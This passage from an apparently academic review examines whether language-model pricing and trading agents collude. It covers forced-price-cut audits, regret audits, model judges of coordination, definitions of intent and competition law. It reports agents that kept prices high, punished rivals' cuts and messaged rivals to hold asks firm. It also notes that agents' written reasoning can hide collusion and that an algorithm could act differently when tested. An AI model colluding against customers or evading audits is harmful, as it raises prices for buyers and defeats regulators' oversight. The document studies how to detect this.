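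| Messages | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 451 (381 to 521) |
| Messages and CEO pressure | 96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | 378 (200 to 593) |

Sellers that could send messages kept their asks higher and moved them closer together over time. Another language model scored their written reasoning and found more signs of coordination. The effect on trade prices is less certain, because the difference is 2.81 and a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of about −0.2 to 5.8, which includes zero. The effect of CEO pressure is much clearer, since its interval is far from the others.

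Sellers with messages earned less on average than sellers without them, probably because they made fewer trades, although the profit intervals overlap. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests about 80 trades without messages, 43 with messages and 23 with CEO pressure, out of a possible 150. These are only estimates, because Agrawal and colleagues average prices by round and not by trade. The sellers would have earned 600 by selling all 150 lots at just 84, so if they were colluding, they did it ineffectively.

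The CEO's note changes the sellers' goal to a high average price on completed trades. By that measure, a seller that makes one trade at 97 does better than one that makes ten at 90. Sellers therefore have an obvious reason to hold out for a high price, even if they ignore what the others do. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that pressure may have made sellers more reluctant to lower their prices, even without collusion.

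### Why 90 is not the competitive price

Agrawal and colleagues call prices above 90 supracompetitive. They define the competitive price as one from which neither side has an incentive to deviate, and place it midway between the sellers' cost of 80 and the buyers' value of 100. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, the market clears at any price from 80 to 100. At both 81 and 99, all five buyers want to buy and all five sellers want to sell. The midpoint is a convention for splitting the gains equally, as in the electricity market that Lotfi and colleagues studied.

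All the average prices in the table, including 96.26, are therefore competitive in the textbook sense. A price could exceed the competitive range only if a buyer paid more than 100 and made a loss. The number of trades is a better sign that something went wrong, because competitive theory predicts five trades per round at any of these prices. Each trade adds 20 to the total gains, so 43 trades would mean an efficiency of 29%. The buyers were also language models and may have held out for low prices, so the low efficiency does not show that the sellers were to blame.

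Struski and colleagues object more broadly that studies such as Agrawal and colleagues' treat prices above the competitive level as a sign of collusion, which assumes that agents would reach that level if they did not collude. In Struski and colleagues' own double auction, where traders could not send messages, prices often failed to settle at equilibrium. Their agents also improved on each other's offers one cent at a time, which Agrawal and colleagues interpret as a possible signal between colluding sellers.

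This objection weakens the benchmark but does not prove that the agents in either study weren't colluding. Struski and colleagues did not rule out silent collusion in their own markets. Their prices were also not consistently above equilibrium, since GPT-5.4's average was below it in three of the five rounds. Their results show that nobody knows in advance what prices a market of non-colluding language models will settle at.

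Comparing two groups of sellers does not require that knowledge, because any tendency of GPT-4.1 to settle away from 90 should affect sellers with and without the CEO's note alike. Prices were 5.74 higher with the note, which is evidence that the note raised them. The same reasoning applies to the comparison between sellers with and without messages, although its result is less certain. A message channel is a market rule, but it can raise prices only if sellers use or respond to it, so its effect would come from rules and agents together.

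These comparisons show what raised the price, but not whether the sellers acted as a group. Agrawal and colleagues applied CEO pressure only to sellers that could send messages. If sellers under the same pressure also held out for 96 when they couldn't send messages, it would be much harder to argue that holding out required an agreement.

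## Testing whether anyone enforces the high price

The researchers in the previous section never forced a language-model seller to undercut its rival, so their results don't show whether the rival would have punished a price cut. Calvano and colleagues did force price cuts, but on Q-learning algorithms that had finished training and always answered the same prices in the same way. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so if the rival lowers its price after a forced cut, that could be chance. Tran and Yu address this by running the market twice from the same point, once with the cut and once without.

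### A price cut in a copy of the market

Suppose two agents both charge 1.81 in the pricing game, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Tran and Yu copy the market, including each agent's history and notes. In the copy, they cut one agent's price by 10%, to 1.63, for one period. Both versions then continue for several periods with the same random seeds, which fix the models' random choices. The agents should therefore give the same answers in both versions until the cut changes what they read.

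If the rival charges 1.81 in the original next period and 1.63 in the copy, it has cut its price by as much as the other agent did, a response of 1 per unit. A smaller response isn't necessarily punishment, because at these prices even a seller that cares only about current profit would follow about 43% of the cut, to 1.73.

The table shows what an agent earns from the cut if it returns to 1.81 after one period. Without the cut, it would earn 0.328 in each period. The net gain is in units of one period's Nash profit (0.223), with second-period profit discounted by 5%.

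| Rival's response | Rival's next price | Profit in the two periods | Net gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | 0.367 and 0.328 | +0.18 |
| Best price for the current period | 1.73 | 0.367 and 0.286 | 0.00 |
| Full match | 1.63 | 0.367 and 0.229 | −0.24 |

Tran and Yu count a rival's response to a price cut as enforcement if it is larger than a short-sighted seller's would be and the cut is unprofitable. An unprofitable cut alone is not enough, because one pair of agents they trained charged 1.50, close to the Nash price, and a 10% cut lost money even though the rival ignored it. The definition also covers a seller that copies its rival's last price, since copying can make undercutting unprofitable.

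To check the method, they ran pairs of copies with no price cut in either. The rival acted identically in both copies in 94–98% of cases when the model ran on their own servers, but in only 23–45% when they used a model through OpenAI's service, which does not reliably reproduce outputs from the same seed. The mismatches add noise to the estimates but do not bias them.

### An index that changes when behaviour does not

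A researcher who looked only at an outcome index could mistake a simple habit for a cartel. Like Dou and colleagues' simulations, Tran and Yu's trading market has informed traders and noise traders. The asset's average value is zero. The market's depth, *s*, is the typical size of the noise traders' orders relative to the typical variation in the asset's value. A given order moves the price less in a deeper market, so profit-seeking traders should trade more there. Doubling the depth doubles both the Nash and cartel orders.

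Now suppose that each of *I* traders orders *b* units per unit of value, whatever the depth. The outcome index, based here on total orders instead of prices, is then

2*I*/(*I* − 1) × (1 − √*I* · *b*/*s*).

For two traders with *b* = 1, this is 4 × (1 − √2/*s*). The table shows total orders per unit of value.

| Depth | Actual orders | Nash orders | Cartel orders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | −1.7 |
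| 1.41 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1.89 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2.00 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 1.2 |

The two traders' behaviour never changes, but they look more than competitive at a depth of 1, exactly competitive at 1.41 and like a perfect cartel at 1.89.

Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by letting it trade against copies of itself at a depth of 2. It learned this rule, ordering exactly the asset's value, and reached an index of 1.18 with profits about as high as a cartel's. But it ordered the same amount when it traded alone, and when it was forced to deviate, its rival did not respond. In a separate run at a depth of 1, the model learned the same rule, and its index was −1.62.

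Changing the scale of a market can expose such habits, because any equilibrium, collusive or not, has the same index at every scale. In the pricing game, Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten. The pair that charged 1.50 had learned to add 0.50 to its cost. When the cost was 10 and the Nash price 14.73, it charged about 10.50, and its index fell from 0.06 to −0.94. Qwen3-32B, which they prompted but did not train, charged almost exactly the monopoly price at the original scale, with an index of 0.96, but its index was 0.25 at the larger scale.

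However, a stable index doesn't prove that agents are colluding. GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning had an index of 1.2 in a shallow trading market and 1.4 in a deep one. At a depth of 2, each agent ordered 1.88 per unit of value when alone, 0.92 with one rival and 0.91 with two. The model seems to halve its order whenever it has rivals, and with one rival, the halved order happens to be close to the cartel level.

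### Agents that cannot collude and agents told to punish

A placebo is an agent with no reason or no opportunity to collude. Tran and Yu use traders without a rival and agents that care only about the current period. They also run the same prompt with and without a real rival. Qwen3-8B traded more aggressively when the prompt mentioned that others might know the asset's value, but adding a real rival made no clear difference, so the agent was responding to the prompt rather than to the rival.

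Results from short-sighted agents also cast doubt on treating responses to past prices as evidence of punishment. In Fish and colleagues' data, GPT-4 matched at most about 10% of a change in its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu told another model, gpt-oss-20b, to ignore future profits, which left it no reason to punish, yet it matched 21%, about twice as much as GPT-4.

The audit also needs agents known to punish, to check that the test can detect punishment. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and drop to the Nash price after a cut. The rival's response was 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money. Traders given a similar instruction also responded clearly, as long as they could see each other's orders.

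When traders saw only the total of all orders, the test no longer reliably detected punishment, even though the agents had been told to punish. Random orders often set off punishments by accident, and the extra response to a real deviation was too small to distinguish from zero. This weakens part of the evidence that traders without such instructions don't punish. Two of the 140 tests on them showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce, but the traders could see each other's orders in only 24 tests. Those 24 are more convincing, and none of them showed a response.

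In the pricing game, Q-learning algorithms punished undercutting with a response of 1.30 per unit, which made it unprofitable. In the main trading market, they scored 0.86 on the index, but the rival did not respond to the deviation, which gained 23% of a period's Nash profit. Algorithms that ignored the future scored even higher, at 1.24, so the threat of punishment cannot explain the low level of trading. In a low-noise market like the one where Dou and colleagues found trigger strategies, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable.

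### Equal profits with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu also trained Qwen3-0.6B in the pricing game against two kinds of scripted rival. One copied the agent's previous price. If the agent cut its price, it won customers for one period, but the rival made the same cut in the next, so the agent learned to keep its price high. The other rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half the periods. The agent could deter these cuts for a while only by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the Nash price and the rival's latest price. It never learned to do this and learned to match the rival's price instead.

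They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table compares agents trained against the copying rival with those from the first training run against the cheating rival.

| Rival in training | Usual price | Profit relative to Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Net gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheating | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

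Both pairs charge twice their cost and earn almost the same profits. The agents trained against a copying rival had learned to avoid price cuts that would be punished, but not to punish cuts themselves, so either could have gained by undercutting, whereas undercutting loses money in the other pair. Ordinary prices hardly vary in either pair, so no statistical analysis of past prices could tell them apart. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, forced price cuts correctly identified the one that punishes.

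This training did not reliably produce enforcement. Of nine training runs against the cheating rival, seven produced pairs with high prices, but only four of those seven made a 10% price cut unprofitable, two of them narrowly. In the remaining two runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the share of runs that produce enforcement is 14–79%. A different training algorithm produced enforcement in all three of its runs.

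Even where enforcement occurred, it was weak. In the first run, price cuts of 2% and 5% were profitable, while a 20% cut lost heavily. The result for a 10% cut can depend on how many periods the test covers. If two agents copy each other's last price, a cut from 2.00 to 1.80 passes back and forth between them. The agent that started it gains 0.395 of a period's Nash profit in each period when its price is lower and loses 0.434 in each period when its price is higher. With future profits discounted by 5% per period, it loses 0.18 in the long run. But after nine periods, the length of this test, it is ahead by 0.20 because it has had five gains and only four losses. Some pairs that failed the test might therefore have passed over a different number of periods.

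The agents failed to learn price wars because they rarely tried them. In each of the nine runs, the agent started a war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers to a cheating rival, although a war early in an episode would have earned more than matching the rival's price. When Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a war and let the agent learn from it, the agent learned to start wars in all four runs. But in three of those runs, the copies of the agent did so only in situations like those in training, such as early in an episode or after a cut from the monopoly price. When a rival cut 10% from their usual price of 2.00, they only matched the cut. A test at one price and time can therefore miss punishment that the same agent would use at other prices or times.

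### Models that received only a prompt

Of nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. When the rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 lowered its own by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, while a short-sighted seller would have lowered its price by only 0.37. When Tran and Yu told GPT-5.2 to care only about current profit, its response fell to 0.45, close to that of a short-sighted seller.

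Punishment did not guarantee a successful cartel. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. In another, both firms charged more than the monopoly price and earned less than they would have at the Nash equilibrium. Two sessions settled at low prices, one ended with very different prices at the two firms, and prices in the last two were still falling after 100 periods. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash level, but the 95% interval runs from 0.87 to 1.41, which includes the Nash level.

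Tran and Yu returned to the two cartel-like sessions and forced six more price cuts in each. The rival matched all of them. In the session where both firms charged 1.81, the researchers also changed the goal to current profit while keeping the history and the agents' notes. The response fell to 0.40, so GPT-5.2 was not just repeating a habit or following its notes. The size of the response is better evidence here than the profit from cutting, because cuts lost about as much under the current-profit goal. However, the researchers chose both sessions after seeing the prices.

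### Where the test can fail

A one-period price cut cannot reveal a seller that retaliates only after several periods of low prices. The two markets are also simple, and the models that Tran and Yu trained have at most 4 billion parameters, which is very small for a language model. They also prompted models with freely available weights and four models through OpenAI's service, but of those four they tested only GPT-5.2 in the pricing game. They tested no frontier model from any other company. One model out of nine is therefore a poor estimate of how common punishment is among current agents.

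The method also requires a market that the researcher can copy. A regulator cannot copy a live marketplace with its customers and competing firms. It would have to simulate the market, or force price cuts in some real markets and compare them with similar ones, which would give less precise results.

A firm could also hide collusion from a simulation by having its algorithm behave differently during the test. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted less during emissions tests than on the road. Even without deception, a pricing algorithm faces far more situations in use than anyone can simulate.

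An intermediate option is to query the algorithm without running the market. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) assumes that an auditor can query each firm's pricing policy after learning has stopped. The auditor uses the answers to work out which prices would follow which, then looks for patterns typical of reward and punishment. For Q-learning algorithms, two of the measures were strongly correlated with a profit-based collusion index. This is encouraging, but it is not enough to show that the measures detect punishment, because high profits can also arise without it. The approach would also be harder to apply to a language model that reads 100 periods of history and its own notes, because the number of possible situations is enormous.

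### Audits based on regret

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that uses only the data a seller's algorithm records while it is in use. It measures how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one, given the market conditions at the time. This is the seller's calibrated regret:

*R* = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)].

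Here *p*ₜ is the price in round *t*, *u*ₜ gives the profit from any price in that round, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another. The seller passes if its regret falls towards zero over time. In the pricing game, a seller that always charges 1.81 against a rival at 1.81 earns 0.328 per period, but it could earn 0.368 by charging about 1.62. Its regret therefore stays at about 0.04, or 12% of its profit, and it fails.

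Checking each price separately matters when a seller has private information. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a seller can recognise buyers who would pay little. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. No single price would have earned it more, so a test against the best fixed price would not flag it. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

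Regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, so it leaves out the response that Tran and Yu measure. In both of their pairs that charge 2.00, either agent could earn about 31% more in the current period by charging 1.69. Both pairs therefore have the same regret, although only one enforces its high price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the audit flags both sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes and sellers that have learned collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move.

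Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller can fail without colluding. They argue that regulators could still require every seller to pass, because good algorithms that pass already exist. This is a reasonable rule for protecting buyers. If all the sellers pass and the auditor knows their costs, the auditor can also conclude that none of them is giving up much profit to keep prices high. But a failure does not show whether the remedy is to stop retaliation or to fix a bad algorithm.

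The result also depends on how precisely the auditor knows the seller's cost. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) found Q-learning sellers that failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely but passed when the auditor allowed for much higher costs. For example, if the seller at 1.81 had a cost of 1.39 instead of 1, then 1.81 would be its most profitable price against a rival at 1.81. An auditor who knew only that the cost was between 1 and 1.50 would have to let the seller pass.

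Sales records also do not show what would have happened at other prices. The original audit requires sellers to charge every possible price some of the time. The 2025 version drops this requirement but assumes the worst about prices the seller never tried, so a seller that rarely experiments may have trouble proving it is competitive. Hartline and colleagues also say their method needs a lot of data, which makes it best suited to online markets with frequent sales.

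*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses regret differently, to study teams of language models that are supposed to cooperate. The agents schedule meetings, assign software tasks or transfer hospital patients. The researchers compare the team's result with the best possible one, and measure whether a suspected group within the team loses less than the other members. This method does not carry over directly to a market, because sellers are supposed to compete and have no shared goal to betray.

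Nakamura and colleagues' use of a control group does carry over. They gave two agents a private message channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with teams that had no such channel. The pair's advantage over the rest of the team rose for 11 of 19 models. Chance alone would produce a rise for about half of them, so this is weak evidence that the channel had an effect. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of 19. They also note that the channel gives agents more room to communicate, so its effect may not be due to secrecy.

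### Random traders as a placebo

Tran and Yu did not use random traders as a placebo. Short-sighted agents ignore the future but still try to make a profit, while random traders do not pursue profit at all. If prices stay high among short-sighted agents, they can be explained without any threat about the future, and if they also stay high among random traders, they can be explained without even a profit motive.

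A random trader also shows how the two kinds of audit differ. It ignores its rivals, so it does not respond to a forced price cut. But it would usually fail a regret audit, because it keeps choosing prices that earn less than other prices would. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that sellers that do not optimise can fail it, but consider this a minor problem because few businesses would want such an algorithm.

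Random traders are a poor baseline in the pricing game, where every price takes effect. Fish and colleagues' prompt gives a maximum price of 1.5 to 2.5 times the monopoly price, or about 2.89 to 4.81. A seller picking prices at random between its cost of 1 and that maximum would charge 1.94 to 2.91 on average, depending on the maximum. This would put its price index between 1.0 and 3.2, at or above the cartel level, only because of the range it drew from.

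Random traders are a more informative comparison in an auction, where the rules decide which offers lead to trades. In the metal market of Agrawal and colleagues, sellers' costs were 80 and buyers' values were 100. Random traders that never made a loss would trade there at about 90 on average if sellers could ask up to 200. The language-model sellers under pressure from their "CEO" averaged 96.26, which the rules and random offers alone would not produce. Their low number of trades, roughly 23 out of a possible 150, is weaker evidence, since random traders would complete only about eight.

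## What agents write, and what counts as intent

Researchers can force a price cut only in a market they can copy, but a language model can explain its offers in any market. If those explanations were reliable, an auditor could read them instead of forcing price cuts. Tran and Yu compared what pricing agents wrote with how they responded to forced cuts. Among the models not told to punish, only GPT-5.2 both wrote about retaliation and retaliated.

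### Words and deeds

The table shows how often the agents' responses contained "price war" or words beginning with "retaliat", and how much each agent lowered its price per unit of its rival's forced price cut. A seller that cared only about current profit would lower its price by about 0.3 to 0.4 per unit.

| Agent | Responses with these terms | Response to a forced cut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 1.01 |
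| GPT-5.2, current profit only | 2% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning (two runs) | 15–16% | 0.25–0.38 |
| Same, current profit only (two runs) | 9–12% | 0.28–0.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | 0.02 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | 0% | 1.72 |

GPT-5.2's words were a fairly good guide to its behaviour. When its goal changed to current profit, it almost never mentioned price wars and no longer matched price cuts in full. Qwen3-8B mentioned price wars in about one response in ten even when future profits did not count, which suggests that much of this language is habitual. The agent told to punish reacted most strongly but never used such terms, probably because its instructions described the punishment in other words.

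The percentages are only roughly comparable between models. The search could cover Qwen3-8B's reasoning but only GPT-5.2's visible text, because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning. The search also can't distinguish a threat to start a price war from a wish to avoid one.

A specific written rule is better evidence of intent than a phrase, but it isn't enough to establish intent either. Nine of GPT-5.2's 16 final plans contained a rule to match a rival's lower price, as did six of gpt-oss-20b's 40. Yet gpt-oss-20b did not match cuts in the tests. Its rules mostly covered prices near the Nash level, where matching is close to the most profitable response anyway. Even GPT-5.2 stopped following its written plan to match cuts once its goal was current profit.

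Agents' messages differed most from their actions in the trading market, where Tran and Yu let two agents exchange one short message per period. Qwen3-8B agents proposed acting together in 79% or 84% of their messages, depending on whether they could see each other's orders. These figures exclude messages sent when the asset had its average value and there was little reason to trade. None of the messages in the sample threatened a partner that traded too much, and no agent responded when the researchers forced its partner to trade too much.

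Traders in this market collude by trading less, but in more than half of the messages the agents suggested trading more, as in "Let's buy in coordination to maximize profit," so they were not proposing a cartel. The outcome indices imply that their total orders were more than twice the Nash amount. A monitor that searched for the language of coordination would have flagged this market even though trading was more aggressive than under ordinary competition.

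The opposite error is also possible. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that agents can keep prices above the Nash level without any cooperative language in their reasoning.

### How a model judge scores coordination

Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model. In the metal market that Agrawal and colleagues built, GPT-4.1-mini scored each seller's reasoning for coordination after every round, from 1 (very low or none) to 4 (very high). It did not see the messages between sellers.

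The judge's instructions define coordination as "deliberate or implicit strategies considered or employed" to work with other sellers and distort the auction for mutual benefit. This includes strategies that a seller considers and rejects. The definition also requires the judge to guess why a seller follows other sellers' prices. Suppose the other asks are around 96 and a seller with a cost of 80 decides to ask 96 too. It may be supporting a cartel, or it may have concluded that 96 is the going rate. In either case, it could write that it sees no reason to undercut yet.

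An agent's reasoning may reveal little about its intent, as one example from Agrawal and colleagues shows. In the first round, a seller noted that undercutting might bring in trades but that "patience may yield higher margins", which a seller acting alone could easily write. The seller was much clearer in its message to the other sellers, urging them to hold firm on higher asks and not undercut each other too quickly.

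Agrawal and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it score 500 rounds ten times each. The scores agreed almost perfectly, at 0.948 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The judge could still be consistently mistaking price-following for coordination. There is some reason to suspect this, because sellers without a message channel still received scores that indicated cooperation, even though after the first ten rounds they asked for no more than 90, the price that Agrawal and colleagues treat as competitive.

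Tran and Yu compared their judge's labels with those of two annotators, who independently labelled 100 of the trading agents' responses. Of these, 75 came from agents that had no instruction to punish. The judge found cooperation in three of the 75 and the annotators found none. The word "punish" also has to be read in context. In 382,700 notes and reasoning traces, agents without an instruction to punish used the word 48 times, always about the market's reaction, such as when a large order moved the price too far.

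Researchers could test a judge more directly with a placebo, by having the judge score a seller whose rivals are simple programs that ignore everything the seller does. Coordination would be impossible, so any high scores would be false alarms.

Struski and colleagues used written reasoning more modestly, comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on turns when it improved an offer slightly with its reasoning on turns when it accepted the other side's price. The model used more words about strategy and margins, such as "position" and "maximize", before small improvements, and more words about urgency and completion, such as "waiting" and "secure", before accepting. This fits the idea that agents first pursue profit and later try to avoid failing to trade.

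But Struski and colleagues claim only that these words distinguish the two kinds of turn, not that they cause the decision. Their caution is justified, because a model that has decided on a trade, for whatever reason, is likely to write about securing it. They also limit the finding to Gemini, the only one of their three models with visible reasoning.

### A definition of intention that researchers can test

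*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) warns that studies of scheming by AI systems often describe behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires that the findings do not support. One remedy is to define intention by what an agent would do if circumstances changed.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would stop watering them if they were certain to grow anyway.

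The definition of intent excludes side effects. For example, if Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to receive the money anyway.

In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and *U* the agent's payoff. The agent intends the outcome *Y* if

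E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed at its value under π].

*Y* must also contain nothing superfluous, or Bob could count as intending both the payment and the loss of the car.

To apply this version, a researcher must know the agent's goals and beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the researcher guarantees the outcome and observes whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always acts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Language-model sellers often do not meet these conditions, so a change in their behaviour is evidence of intention but not proof.

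### Why match a price cut?

In the pricing game described earlier, suppose both sellers charge 1.81. The rival then cuts its price by 10%, to 1.63, and the agent expects that price to last one more period. The agent's profit in that period depends on its own price as follows.

| Agent's price | Profit in the current period |
|---|---|
| 1.81 (no response) | 0.229 |
| 1.63 (full match) | 0.282 |
| 1.54 (most profitable) | 0.290 |

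Matching the cut earns more than ignoring it, so the agent needs no wish to punish its rival in order to lower its price. What current profit cannot explain is why it stops at 1.63 when 1.54 would earn more. (The audit's benchmark of 43% is the gap between 1.54 and 1.62, the most profitable price against a rival at 1.81, as a share of the cut.)

Suppose the agent were guaranteed that the rival's later prices would be the same as after a full match, whatever the agent charges today. An agent that wants the highest total profit would then switch from 1.63 to 1.54. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it matched the cut in order to influence the rival's later prices. A seller that cares only about current profit would charge 1.54 with or without the guarantee, so it does not intend to influence those prices.

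A third seller might copy its rival's last price by a fixed rule. It would keep copying under the guarantee, so the behavioural test would show no intention to influence the rival. But copying can count as enforcement, so sellers can enforce a high price without intending to.

GPT-5.2 looks more like the first seller. In one plan it wrote "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", and it stopped matching in full when only current profit counted. This is good evidence that it matched for the sake of future profits. It is weaker evidence that it meant to punish, because a full match is milder than the most profitable response. The agent may have wanted to deter further cuts, or to avoid starting a price war.

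Telling the agent that its rival's later prices are fixed would be a more direct test than changing the agent's goal, but it also has problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The agent might change its price because it believes the rival's prices are fixed, or because it thinks the prompt calls for it to play a different kind of seller.

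Ward and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4. The model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the added sentence named the explosive and so revealed the danger. A naive reading of the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

The test also needs market conditions in which the most profitable price differs clearly from a full match. If the rival were certain to return to 1.81 at once, the most profitable price would be 1.62, which a researcher could hardly tell from a full match at 1.63.

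Some evidence will be insufficient to judge an agent's intent. For such cases, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) offers a procedure that scores the agent's behaviour for intention and agency. If the scores are inconclusive, the procedure generates similar scenarios and tests those too. For a pricing agent, these could be price cuts of different sizes at different starting prices.

Definitions of intention also disagree. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adds the requirement that the intended outcome be the best for the agent among those its action could produce. Suppose the rival usually returns to 1.81 after a match but occasionally jumps to 2.40 by mistake. The agent profits most from the mistake, so under this definition it intended 2.40 and not 1.81. Ward and colleagues avoid this result by asking which outcomes gave the agent a reason to act.

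Higher costs for customers are a side effect under Ward and colleagues' definition, because a seller charges 1.81 for the profit and gains nothing from the customers' loss itself. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) distinguishes direct intent from oblique intent, a broader legal category that covers almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. By that standard, a seller that understands its market intends its customers to pay more.

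### What competition law prohibits

Courts applying competition law mostly avoid these questions because they look for an agreement between firms. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a formal agreement.

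Parallel pricing alone is not enough to establish collusion under US or EU law. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs who allege parallel conduct must also allege facts that suggest an agreement. In its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the European Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Firms in a market with few sellers can see each other's prices and respond independently, as shops do when they advertise that they will match any lower price. A ban on such responses would require firms to ignore their competitors' prices.

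Courts and economists can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same sellers. Two agents that silently learn to punish price cuts are colluding in the economic sense, but they may have made no agreement for a court to find. Harrington argues that US law does not cover this kind of collusion and proposes that legislators prohibit certain pricing algorithms. Conversely, managers who agree to fix prices break the law even if the cartel fails.

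The messages in Agrawal and colleagues' market thus matter more legally than the sellers' private reasoning. If human managers had urged competitors to maintain higher asks, a court could treat this as evidence of an agreement. It is harder to say how far a firm is responsible for messages that its agent sends without its knowledge. Ashton suggests that an algorithm's intention might help a court judge its owner's complicity. An owner who reads an agent's plan to keep prices high and leaves the agent running is in a different position from one who never saw the plan, but even the owner who read it has not necessarily agreed to anything with a competitor.

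In August 2024, the Justice Department brought the best-known US case on pricing software, suing RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that competing landlords supplied private data that the software used to recommend rents to all of them. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents and require any private data used to train it to be at least 12 months old. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one seller could not see its rival's prices, which they see as support for the theory behind the case. However, their sellers used each other's past prices without a shared pricing service, so the experiment does not reproduce the arrangement alleged in the case.

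Recent state laws also focus on shared software. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using them as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt the prices they recommend. A 2025 New York law restricts landlords' use of software that combines data from several owners to recommend rents.

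Two shops that separately choose the same language model and let it read each other's public prices might count as using a shared algorithm under California law. But a plaintiff would still have to show conspiracy or coercion, and a forced price cut that the rival matches would not prove either.

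## What changing the rules or the agents reveals

An operator who wants lower prices can change the market's rules or replace its agents. If the price then falls, that does not prove that whatever was changed had caused the high price. Suppose two sellers charge 1.81 in the pricing game and a regulator caps prices at the Nash level of 1.47. The price drops to 1.47 whether the sellers were punishing price cuts, following a fixed rule or misjudging demand. The missing cap would be an odd explanation for the high price, since the short-sighted sellers that Keppo and colleagues tested charged 1.47 without one.

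An intervention helps identify a cause only if the possible causes would produce different results. Hiding each seller's prices from the other is therefore more informative than a price cap. If fear of retaliation keeps the price at 1.81, hiding prices should lower it, because the sellers can no longer easily detect a price cut. But a seller that always adds 0.81 to its cost would keep charging 1.81. For this reason, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, call for testbeds in which researchers can vary rules and agents separately.

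### Fines and a written prohibition

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, changed the rules of the market in which Lin and colleagues had found language-model firms dividing two goods between them. They ran three versions, including one with no regulation and one in which the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, but without enforcement.

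In the third version, a program monitored the firms' output. A firm that kept specialising received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, and in some cases a suspension. It could regain good standing by producing both goods again. The researchers call these rules a "governance graph", a public list of each status a firm can have and what moves it from one to another. Every round, each firm read a notice with its own status and its rival's.

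Each run received a score from 0 (no sign of market division) to 4 (severe). With costs of 40 and 50, a run counts as severe if a firm produces more than about five times as much of one good as of the other, compared with 1.75 times as much at the Nash outcome. The table covers 90 runs per version, across three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

| Version | Average score | Severe division | Firms' total profit |
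|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Enforced sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

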